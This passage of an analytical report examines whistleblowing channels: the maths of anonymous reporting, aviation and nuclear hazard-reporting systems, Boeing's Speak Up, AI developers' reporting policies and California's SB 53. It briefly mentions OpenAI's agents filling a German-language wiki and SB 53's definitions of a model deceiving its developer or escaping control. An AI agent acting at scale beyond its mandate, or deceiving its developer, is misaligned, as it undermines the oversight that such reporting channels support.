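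If k people could have written the report, a manager who guesses blindly will be right one time in k, or 17 per cent of the time when k is six. But managers don't guess blindly. The report may have arrived two days after the engineer asked where the test results were, or contain a phrase that she often uses. Suppose that such a clue is L times as likely to appear if she wrote the report as it would be if any one of her colleagues did. If the manager suspected everyone equally at first, the chance that she is the author is now

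L ÷ (L + k − 1)

If six people could have written a tip, a clue that is five times as likely if one of them is the author raises the chance that she wrote it from 17 to 50 per cent. A second, independent clue that is four times as likely if she is the author raises it to 80 per cent. In a pool of 80 people, the same two clues would raise it to only about 20 per cent. A careless phrase or an awkward date is therefore much more likely to identify the reporter when the pool is small.

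The formula applies to a manager who weighs clues sensibly, but an angry manager may decide that the reporter is the colleague he likes least. When only a few people could have sent an anonymous report, he may therefore punish someone who had nothing to do with it.

Investigators can also give the reporter away. If they ask for the cyberattack logs of one model on the day after the report arrives, the manager will know what was reported and can work out who had access. They could ask for the logs of every model released that year instead, which would take longer but could pass as a routine check. The reporter could also wait before writing, so that the timing no longer identifies her, but the team would keep using the untested model in the meantime.

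### When an anonymous option adds findings

The calculation in the previous section, for a company with 30 named reports, can be made general. Suppose that a company with only named channels receives N reports and substantiates a share s of them, giving N × s findings. It then allows anonymous reports. A share d of the existing reporters switch to anonymity, M new people report who would have kept quiet, and investigators substantiate a share a of all anonymous reports. The number of findings is now

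(1 − d) × N × s + d × N × a + M × a

Subtracting the original N × s leaves the gain from new reports minus the loss from switchers. The anonymous option adds findings if

M × a > d × N × (s − a)

Suppose N is 100, s is 50 per cent, a is 35 per cent and d is 30 per cent. The 30 people who switch reduce the number of findings by 30 × 0.15, or 4.5. Each new report adds 0.35 of a finding on average, so 13 new reports make up the loss (13 × 0.35 = 4.55). In general, each switch loses s − a findings on average and each new report adds a, so a company of any size needs more than (s ÷ a) − 1 new reporters for each one who switches, which is 0.43 in this example.

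The result depends heavily on a, the share of anonymous reports that investigators can substantiate. If they could substantiate 45 per cent, four new anonymous reports would be enough, but at 20 per cent the company would need 46. Improving how it handles anonymous reports may therefore do as much good as persuading more people to send them.

Published rates probably overstate *a*, the share of anonymous reports that are substantiated, because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for insufficient information. If a company closed 20 of every 100 anonymous reports for that reason and substantiated 34 per cent of the other 80, it would have about 27 findings per 100 reports received. With *a* at 27 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even point would double to 26 new reports.

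The formula also applies the whole gap between s and a to switchers, although part of that gap reflects what people choose to report anonymously. In NAVEX's pooled data, only 7 per cent of reports about imminent threats and 8 per cent of those about data privacy are anonymous, and investigators confirm most reports in both categories. The anonymous share is 40 per cent for discrimination and 43 per cent for workplace civility, and investigators confirm fewer than half of the reports in those categories.

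NAVEX's figures for all 24 types of report allow an estimate of this effect. If anonymity made no difference within each type, investigators would still confirm about 54 per cent of named reports and 49 per cent of anonymous ones, because the two groups differ in their mix of subjects. That five-point difference is about a third of the 16-point gap between the medians. The estimate is crude, since it compares pooled rates with medians, and some types may have low confirmation rates partly because so many of the reports are anonymous.

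If switchers and newcomers have different confirmation rates, the new reports have to make up for a loss of d × N × (s − a₁) confirmed reports, where a₁ is the rate for switchers. If that rate fell only to 45 per cent and investigators confirmed 20 per cent of newcomers' reports, eight new reports would be enough. It would take 26 if the rates were 20 per cent for switchers and 35 per cent for newcomers.

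The formula's biggest omission is severity, since it counts a padded expense claim and an untested model as one finding each. If newcomers' findings were on average three times as serious as the others, five new reports would outweigh the loss in the main example. If their findings were mostly about petty rudeness, even 13 might not be enough. Frightened people may well have the most serious things to report, but the data here don't establish that.

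Unconfirmed reports also take up the time of investigators and of the people accused. At break-even in the main example, the company still has 50 findings, but 63 unconfirmed reports instead of 50. Some new reports may add no finding because a colleague has already reported the same thing under her own name.

### The two-way anonymous inbox

Most remedies try to give investigators some of what they would get from knowing the reporter's name. The cheapest is a two-way anonymous inbox. The reporter receives a case number and chooses a password when she files her report, then uses both to log in later and answer questions. This lets investigators interview her in writing, though slowly.

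It also lets the reporter release details in stages. The engineer could first say that someone skipped a test on the newest model, which 80 people might know. If the investigator's questions are sensible, she could then mention the folder. That would still narrow the possible reporters to six people, but she would have chosen that risk after learning something about who was reading.

Young proposed several protections for such a system. Reporters would connect through Tor, a network that passes messages through a chain of computers to hide their origin, and the system would strip identifying data from attached files. At least three investigators would handle each case, and none could open a report alone. They would give the reporter a reasonable period to reply, never a fixed time, so she could choose the safest moment. If the time were fixed, a manager could see who was at her desk when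 the answer arrived.

None of this helps with the two-thirds of anonymous reporters who never return. Their silence may also count against them. Young expected investigators to find a whistleblower less credible if she did not answer, because people tend to read bad intentions into an unanswered message, but she may be afraid or have lost her password. Written answers also lack the tone of voice and quick back-and-forth of an interview. Even if the reporter answers every question, the company still has no witness, and encryption cannot stop a manager from recognising her phrasing.

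### An outside intermediary

An outside intermediary, such as CIRAS or the comparable scheme NASA runs for aviation, knows the reporter's name but keeps it from the company. The intermediary can call the reporter, check that she works where she says she does, and ask about any quarrel with her manager. It can then tell the company's investigators that the source is credible and go back to her whenever they have questions.

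The intermediary needs to understand the subject. A call handler who mostly takes harassment complaints may not know to ask whether the cyberattack test could have run on another system. The reporter also has to trust the intermediary, which may be difficult if the company pays it. A data breach or court order could expose her name, which cannot happen if nobody collects it. Some people will not give their names to anyone, so an intermediary works better as an addition to an anonymous channel than as a replacement for one.

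An intermediary can't solve the problem of a small pool of possible sources either. Once the company hears about the empty folder, it knows that the source is probably one of six people, however carefully the intermediary protects her name. The company's investigators also can't put the engineer's testimony to her manager unless she agrees to come forward.

### Allegation escrow

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a way to spare people from being the first to accuse someone. A reporter gives her allegation to a trusted third party, the escrow agent, who holds it until a set number of other people have made matching allegations and then forwards them all together. The paper's main example was sexual harassment, where a lone accuser often faces attacks on her credibility and other victims come forward only after she has spoken.

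A reporter can't tell whether her deposit will be the first or the one that triggers release, because nobody knows whether anyone else has made one. This secrecy also makes the reports more believable. A second accuser who comes forward after a public allegation may be copying it, but two people who describe the same conduct without knowing of each other's deposits corroborate each other, unless they planned it together. The company then has at least two potential witnesses, which an inbox can't provide.

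Ayres and Unkovic suggest the same method for whistleblowing, because legal protection does not stop informal punishment. Their example is the Los Angeles Police Department, which used to transfer officers who reported wrongdoing to posts far from their homes, a practice known as "freeway therapy". They don't expect escrow to end such treatment, but they think it would make the worst patterns easier to prove.

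They expect escrow to be most useful where true allegations go unreported and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. Harassment often fits, since many harassers have several victims, with an average of 2.3 in one study of labour arbitration cases that they cite. An empty folder that six people can open might fit too. But if each of the six has the 20 per cent chance of reporting assumed earlier, an ordinary channel would get at least one report 74 per cent of the time, while an escrow would get the two it needs only 34 per cent of the time. For the escrow to do as well, each person's chance of reporting would have to rise to about 38 per cent. Safety in numbers might have that effect on very frightened staff, but the paper doesn't measure it.

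The agent must also decide what counts as a match. One engineer may report the missing cyberattack test while another reports that the same manager pressed staff to hurry. Forwarding both reports could leave the first engineer almost as exposed as if she had reported alone, but holding them could keep both allegations from investigators. Matches are also unlikely unless enough people use the system, and people may not bother with it until others do. Ayres and Unkovic add that large employers have legal and practical reasons to resist it.

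Delay is a greater problem with a dangerous AI model than with most of the misconduct the escrow proposal discusses. The proposal would let anyone who has deposited an allegation report it directly at any time. The engineer would need that right because, if her five colleagues never open the folder, her allegation will stay in escrow while the team goes on using the model.

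## Hazard reporting in aviation and nuclear power

A fraud hotline can handle a report of a missing safety test, because the company has a rule and investigators can check whether someone broke it. But suppose the company ran the cyberattack test, and the engineer thinks it was so easy that it didn't show what the model can really do. Nobody has broken a rule, and a competent colleague might disagree with her. Investigators looking for misconduct would probably close her report as unsubstantiated, even if she is right and the model is dangerous.

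Aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with reports used to learn what could go wrong and why. One credible account is enough to act on, because a mistaken warning usually wastes only the time it takes to check. By contrast, investigators trying to establish who broke which rule need enough evidence to justify punishing someone.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned all its pilots, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting. But there was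 no system for warning other airlines, so the warning did not help the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, launched a national reporting programme in 1975. The FAA could fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the regulator, "if you want a system, you cannot be the recipient of the information". The FAA asked NASA, which researches aviation safety but has no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

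### Confidential first, anonymous later

Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved. It stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, keeping no copy. It also destroys the original report.

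A report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is confidential when it arrives and anonymous by the time anyone outside NASA reads it. If reports were anonymous from the start, analysts couldn't phone reporters with questions, and reporters wouldn't get the receipt they need to claim protection from FAA penalties. The drawback is that analysts can't ask any more questions once they have returned the identification strip, which serves as the receipt. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

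The FAA also promises not to use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence, provided that:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the case involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
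- she sent NASA her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The waiver does not cover deliberate breaches, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name. These terms suit a pilot who admits an honest mistake. A similar waiver would do less for an AI engineer who wants to report other people's decisions. She has no licence to lose, and a regulator's promise not to fine her would not stop her manager from cutting her bonus.

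### Warnings without findings

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual volume as more than 10,000 a month and the total since 1976 as over 2.3 million.

Most reports now arrive through airlines' own channels. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA estimated that it would receive 126,000 aviation reports a year, and that airlines would forward 107,100 of these (85 per cent) from forms their staff had filed internally. A warning filed at one airline can now reach the others, which closes the gap that the TWA crash exposed. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

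NASA can send an alert about a reported hazard to whoever is able to fix it. By April 2026, NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Between 2014 and 2023, the most common subjects were the condition of airports (389 of 1,556 alerts) and aircraft systems (295). One alert in 2023 led the FAA to discover that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. After another alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The airport said the area already met the standards, so an investigator looking for violations would not have found any.

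NASA also credits the reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. It acknowledges, however, that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

NASA tells users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports, so ASRS has no substantiation rate. An airport or FAA office that receives an alert has to check the report itself, and NASA has no authority to correct the problem. The number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is, since people choose what to report.

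NASA couldn't use these reports to build a case against anyone, because it has deleted the names in them and no longer knows who the witnesses were. Others decide what happens to the people at fault. In 2023, an alert about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport led the airport to a controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. The airport then worked with its controllers on giving correct ones.

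### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, receives reports itself. It accepts any claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities it regulates, which covers weak engineering as well as broken rules. Unlike NASA, it investigates the claims and can punish companies and individuals. It took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), although such actions can also start with the NRC's own inspections.

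The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts allegations about reactors, reactor suppliers, and "materials" licensees, such as fuel plants and companies that use radioactive sources.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Average, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 268 | 261 | – |
| Reactor concerns substantiated | 26% | 18% | about 22% |
| Materials concerns substantiated | 56% | 39% | about 47% |

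The 2024 rates may change, since some cases were still open. The reactor rates are well below NAVEX's median of 44 per cent, but the two measure different things. The NRC counts each concern within an allegation separately, usually one to three per allegation, and the NRC, not the employer, decides whether each is correct. Workers may also bring the NRC disputes that their employer has already rejected, which are likely to be harder to prove.

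Retaliation, which the NRC calls "discrimination", was the largest category of complaint in 2024. Only 41 per cent of the reactor complaints about it gave enough facts to support a reasonable suspicion. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 retaliation complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Corporate hotlines rarely confirm retaliation either, so a manager's motive remains difficult to prove even when a regulator investigates.

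Anonymous allegations are among the rarest kinds the NRC receives, but more than half of the reports at NAVEX's median customer are anonymous. One likely reason is that a plant worker can give her name to the NRC without giving it to her employer. The NRC assumes that an anonymous allegation comes from someone on site and treats it as a possible sign that staff are reluctant to raise concerns internally.

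In 2024 someone anonymously told the NRC that staff at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to speak up, but the message was too vague to evaluate. NRC inspectors could still assess the plant without more detail from the sender. Late that year, as part of a wider inspection, they interviewed 179 people there and concluded that staff were comfortable raising concerns.

The NRC also protects reporters when it publishes its statistics. It leaves out figures for most smaller licensees because a company with few employees would have a better chance of working out who had complained.

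### Employee concerns programmes at nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators run their own internal channels, known as employee concerns programmes. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida, staff didn't trust the programme, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 20 allegations from people at the site in 2024, compared with four the year before and a median of three per reactor site.

Inspectors first interviewed 12 people in engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. The interviewees felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to use the employee concerns programme. The NRC then interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. It concluded that senior managers' behaviour had discouraged staff from speaking up, and that most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns with their managers.

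The staff of the plant's programme told the NRC they had seen no retaliation complaints, while the NRC received six. The NRC substantiated none of them, and a third of the complainants dropped their cases, so the programme may not have missed any real retaliation. But the plant's internal records alone would not have shown that workers were making such complaints.

An inspection in March 2025 found no new problems with the safety culture at St. Lucie. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about the plant from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025, and to two in the first half of 2026. The fall alone could mean either that managers had improved or that staff had given up on reporting concerns, but the follow-up interviews make improvement the more likely explanation.

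NASA and the NRC interpret a rise in reports in opposite ways. When ASRS reports rose in 2023 to nearly their 2019 level, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The NRC treats a surge of allegations from one plant as a reason to look more closely at the plant's management. Both interpretations make sense, because a pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA is following a routine her industry encourages, while a plant worker who goes to the regulator may have lost faith in her employer.

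### Boeing's Speak Up

In 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees can report concerns about product safety, production quality, workplace safety and ethics. In 2020, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety management by an expert panel. The panel's findings came out in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel drew on seven surveys, more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

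Employees did not understand which of Boeing's reporting systems to use, or when. They distrusted Speak Up's anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Part of the confusion may come from what Boeing had promised, since the panel described Speak Up as a place to report "confidentially" and also wrote of its anonymity. An employee who expects anonymity will feel betrayed if she learns that an investigator knows her name.

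Managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including reports from within their own chain of command. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. Employees who reported did not always learn the outcome.

Telling a manager can be the fastest way to fix a problem, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved such concerns systematically. If three mechanics at different sites each told a supervisor about the same badly fitting part, each supervisor might fix one aircraft and nobody would notice the pattern.

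The panel did not publish the number of Speak Up reports or the share of staff who distrusted the system, so its report is better evidence of what the problems were than of how common they were. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel recommended that Boeing make investigations independent enough for staff to trust, explain and strengthen Speak Up's anonymity, tell those who report concerns what happened, and record concerns that staff raise informally with managers. It gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's administrator cut this to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2024). In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one,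 but did not list those Boeing had completed.

Boeing has since paid the FAA a $3.1 million fine over a series of safety violations (Reuters, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, September 2026). In November its safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said the company needed to stay close to workers on the factory floor to keep difficult safety information flowing while it increases output (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). Neither the fine nor his remarks show whether staff trust Speak Up more than they did in 2024. Repeating the panel's interviews would be a better test.

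### What carries over to other industries

The easiest feature to copy is a recipient who can't punish the reporter. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, and Britain, Canada and Brazil have confidential schemes for aviation. According to NASA, US healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have also developed their own reporting systems. The spread of these systems shows that the idea appeals to many industries, but not that it works equally well in all of them. NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation.

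The railway scheme relies on agreements between the rail regulator and individual companies. NASA says its reporters are protected from fines, loss of licence and action by their employer. A regulator can choose not to fine reporters or suspend their licences, but it usually can't stop an employer from disciplining them without the employer's consent. An AI developer could make the same commitment without waiting for a regulator, but staff would have to trust it to keep its word.

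Other features are harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots a waiver only because it can fine them and suspend their licences. The NRC could interview 75 staff at St. Lucie about the working climate because it can send inspectors into a plant that needs its licence to operate. AI developers face no comparable regulator, so if an internal channel fails, outsiders are unlikely to interview their staff.

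Aviation also has shared technical standards. A pilot, a NASA analyst and an airport manager largely agree on what a taxiway marking is for and what happens if a crew misreads it. If the engineer reported that the cyberattack test was too easy, an analyst would have no equally settled standard for judging the test, and another expert could reasonably dismiss the warning. The Los Angeles airport acted even though its markings met the standard, but it had little to lose by repainting an X, whereas a developer that accepted the engineer's warning might have to delay a model.

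Boeing had a regulator and detailed technical standards, and its staff still distrusted Speak Up, its internal reporting channel. The US transport department's inspector general is now examining how the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German aviation site airliners.de. The panel's main remedies for Speak Up were independent investigators and feedback to reporters. An AI developer could adopt both without a regulator.

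## Reporting channels at AI developers and the laws behind them

Of the nine leading AI developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had published rules for their internal tip channels by June 2026. The other seven had published at most a summary or a general code of conduct. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies for its index.

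OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January 2026, is 13 pages long, up from three in the first version in 2024. Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic told FLI that it released a revised policy to staff in February 2026, and FLI also lists a version dated 24 March. The safety framework has changed since then, with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) taking effect on 8 July.

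| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company; in the EU, also former staff and job applicants | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| What counts | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP; unpublished policies cover other misconduct |
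| Anonymous route | The Integrity Line, in speech or writing | A platform from NAVEX |
| First recipient | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, two business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update; none for safety concerns | None that FLI could find |
| Route to the board | Audit committee or safety committee, when staff judge it appropriate | Regular updates on substantial cases, under the 2024 version of the RSP |

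### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI sorts concerns into misconduct and "AI safety concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work, and it includes "intentional violations of AI policies". An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

If a misconduct report leads to an investigation, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then decides the outcome with the appropriate manager. After some types of case, including retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished them.

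OpenAI responds to a safety concern with a review that it describes as "not considered a formal investigation in nature". The Compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making or have made the decision with enough information. The team can close the matter as a business or policy decision, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review is over but sets no deadline.

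This review checks how a decision was made, so it can end without anyone judging whether the decision was safe. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its part in an incident in which its agents filled a German-language wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If an employee had used the safety track to object to the silence, OpenAI could truthfully have replied that the right people knew the facts.

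OpenAI says it has a separate track because evaluating a safety concern "can be a high context endeavor" that is best handled in ordinary discussions about research and launches. This reasoning has some merit, since a colleague who thinks a test is too easy is not accusing anyone, and looking for someone to blame would make such conversations harder. NASA also collects hazard reports without looking for someone to blame, but it alerts someone who can fix the problem. OpenAI's reviewers may instead conclude that leaders have already considered the risk and accepted it.

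A report from the engineer with the empty results folder could go on either track. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional breach of an AI policy as misconduct. Neither she nor whoever sorts her report can tell from an empty folder whether someone skipped the test deliberately or forgot it. An investigation would have to establish intent, but whoever sorts the report has to choose a track first. California law also requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, and any breach of law counts as misconduct, intentional or not. If she pointed this out in her report, she would have a better claim to an investigation and to the 30-day deadline.

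OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated. If it was, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but a nervous employee could easily read it as advice to keep quiet.

OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line, and that it can reply to her without learning who she is. It may ask to meet her, but she can refuse. A reporter who gives her name has less certainty outside Europe, because only the policy's EU appendix requires OpenAI to get her explicit consent before disclosing her identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure.

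AIWI, the whistleblower-support group, judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. One improvement was that OpenAI put its Compliance team in charge of coordination. AIWI had objected to the heavy involvement of the legal department, whose lawyers have a duty to the company but not to the person making a report. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives. It also found no right of appeal and no way for a dissatisfied whistleblower to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee.

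OpenAI's answers to FLI's questionnaire describe a somewhat more generous system than its published policy. OpenAI ticked "board member or board committee" among those who can receive reports, but the policy lists managers, Compliance, HR, lawyers, security staff and the Integrity Line, and no directors. OpenAI also said that it fully protects people who go to external parties such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. However, it noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and the policy classes leaks to the media as misconduct. Staff would be wise to rely on the policy rather than the questionnaire answers.

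### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic acknowledges that its published policy covers much less than OpenAI's. On a page updated in July 2026, it lists three ways for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential breaches of the RSP. It told FLI that it also has an internal whistleblowing policy on breaches of law, company rules and its own standards. That policy is not public.

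The boundary matters because Anthropic has two safety frameworks. The RSP is voluntary, and its risk thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53 and other laws, also covers cyberattacks. If the engineer worked at Anthropic, her missing cyberattack test would more likely breach the Frontier Compliance Framework than the RSP, and so might fall outside the anonymous channel as the company describes it. Anthropic may well accept anonymous reports under its unpublished policy too, and SB 53 requires an anonymous process for reporting breaches of the law. But outsiders can't check the policy's terms, and staff have to work out which policy applies, as Boeing's employees did with its several reporting systems.

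At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared, this was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. As a scientist, he would understand a report about a missing evaluation much faster than a general compliance officer would, but he would also be close to many of the decisions that staff might complain about.

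Reporters can bypass the officer and go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, if the report concerns his own conduct. Her brother Dario is the chief executive, so this route is least reassuring for complaints about his decisions. FLI gave Anthropic no points on having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, and gave OpenAI and Google full marks.

The February revision also introduced a way for staff to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. Anthropic doesn't treat these inquiries as reports, so the engineer could ask whether the test ran elsewhere without accusing anyone. But if she did nothing more, she might believe she had reported the problem when the company had no duty to investigate it. Written confirmation that her inquiry was not yet a report would remove this risk.

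Anthropic asks reporters to leave sensitive code out of their submissions. The request is reasonable, since another company owns the reporting platform and a leak could be serious. Leaving the code out does little harm to an investigation if the reporter can say where the code or logs are kept. It would do more harm if the evidence were likely to disappear, because the reporter could not submit a copy.

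AIWI could not determine how the policy fits with Anthropic's other rules, or the legal basis for its statement that the law protects staff who raise RSP concerns internally. It praised Anthropic for being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system, including through external reviews.

### What the other developers disclose

FLI rates the policies on 29 points, such as whether investigators are independent and whether the company promises to acknowledge reports within a week. It gives a zero on any point where it finds no information.

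| Developer | Public whistleblowing policy | FLI quality score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for RSP breaches | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is public | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, but its code of ethics mentions one | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 |
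| Z.ai | No | 0.0 |

The order of the top three means little. FLI gave OpenAI zero out of ten for two-way anonymous reporting, although the company's policy describes it. Full marks would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But FLI also gave OpenAI full marks on two scores for deadlines that apply only to misconduct. If those scores were zero, as they would be for a safety concern, the corrected average would fall to about 4.8.

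Google DeepMind's score depends heavily on what Google told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in a questionnaire. In FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google pointed to its public code of conduct and to "several internal policies" that cover whistleblowing. It reported no changes in 2026. Google's answers earned full marks for protecting staff who make responsible disclosures to the media, but it has not published a policy that staff or outsiders could hold it to.

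Meta runs an anonymous line and told FLI that it was developing further protocols for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Under those protocols, all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An engineer who thought the Chief AI Officer was taking reckless risks would therefore report to him, unless the final protocols include an exception. Meta gave these answers about five months after SB 53 took effect. If Meta was already a large developer under that law, it needed a suitable anonymous process by January, though its existing line may have been enough.

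Meta's behaviour has also weakened the effect of its written rules. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta relied on an agreement she signed when she left. Her case shows Meta's AI staff what the company is prepared to enforce, though it isn't about AI safety. FLI recommends that Meta bring its culture into line with its policy.

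xAI has stated that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, and described some of its internal arrangements to FLI in late 2025. Mistral mentions a formal policy and an anonymous channel. FLI found nothing at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped this part of the questionnaire. A low score shows how little a company has disclosed, and its internal system could be better than the score suggests.

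AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for developers to publish their policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

### Nobody publishes report counts

None of the nine developers had given FLI or the public any figures on how its channel performs, and all nine scored zero on that point. An earlier AIWI comparison of six developers had the same result. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics. The nearest exception is Anthropic, which AIWI says informally shared some information on the use of its channel during a review of the RSP with the evaluator METR.

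Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so other large companies should generally be able to. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, shares them with its board and submits them to external reviewers. Those risk reports could easily include a short table of whistleblower reports received, findings and corrective action.

When a developer receives few reports, publishing statistics about them could reveal who sent them. At NAVEX's median rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 reports a year, but perhaps only a handful about AI safety. If it announced that it had received and confirmed one report about a missing cyberattack test, colleagues might work out who had sent it. The US nuclear regulator leaves small licensees out of its statistics for this reason. A developer could combine several years of data, or publish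 only the total number of safety reports and the share that led to a change.

A low count is ambiguous, so these figures would be most useful alongside a staff survey. FLI suggests that good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is the first state law to require AI developers to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. The law bans retaliation by all frontier developers but requires only large ones to run an anonymous channel.

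The whistleblower provisions, which are in the state's Labor Code, protect "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that markedly raises catastrophic risk. A covered employee can report two things:

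- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- that the developer has broken the state's rules on frontier AI, for example by failing to follow its own published framework.

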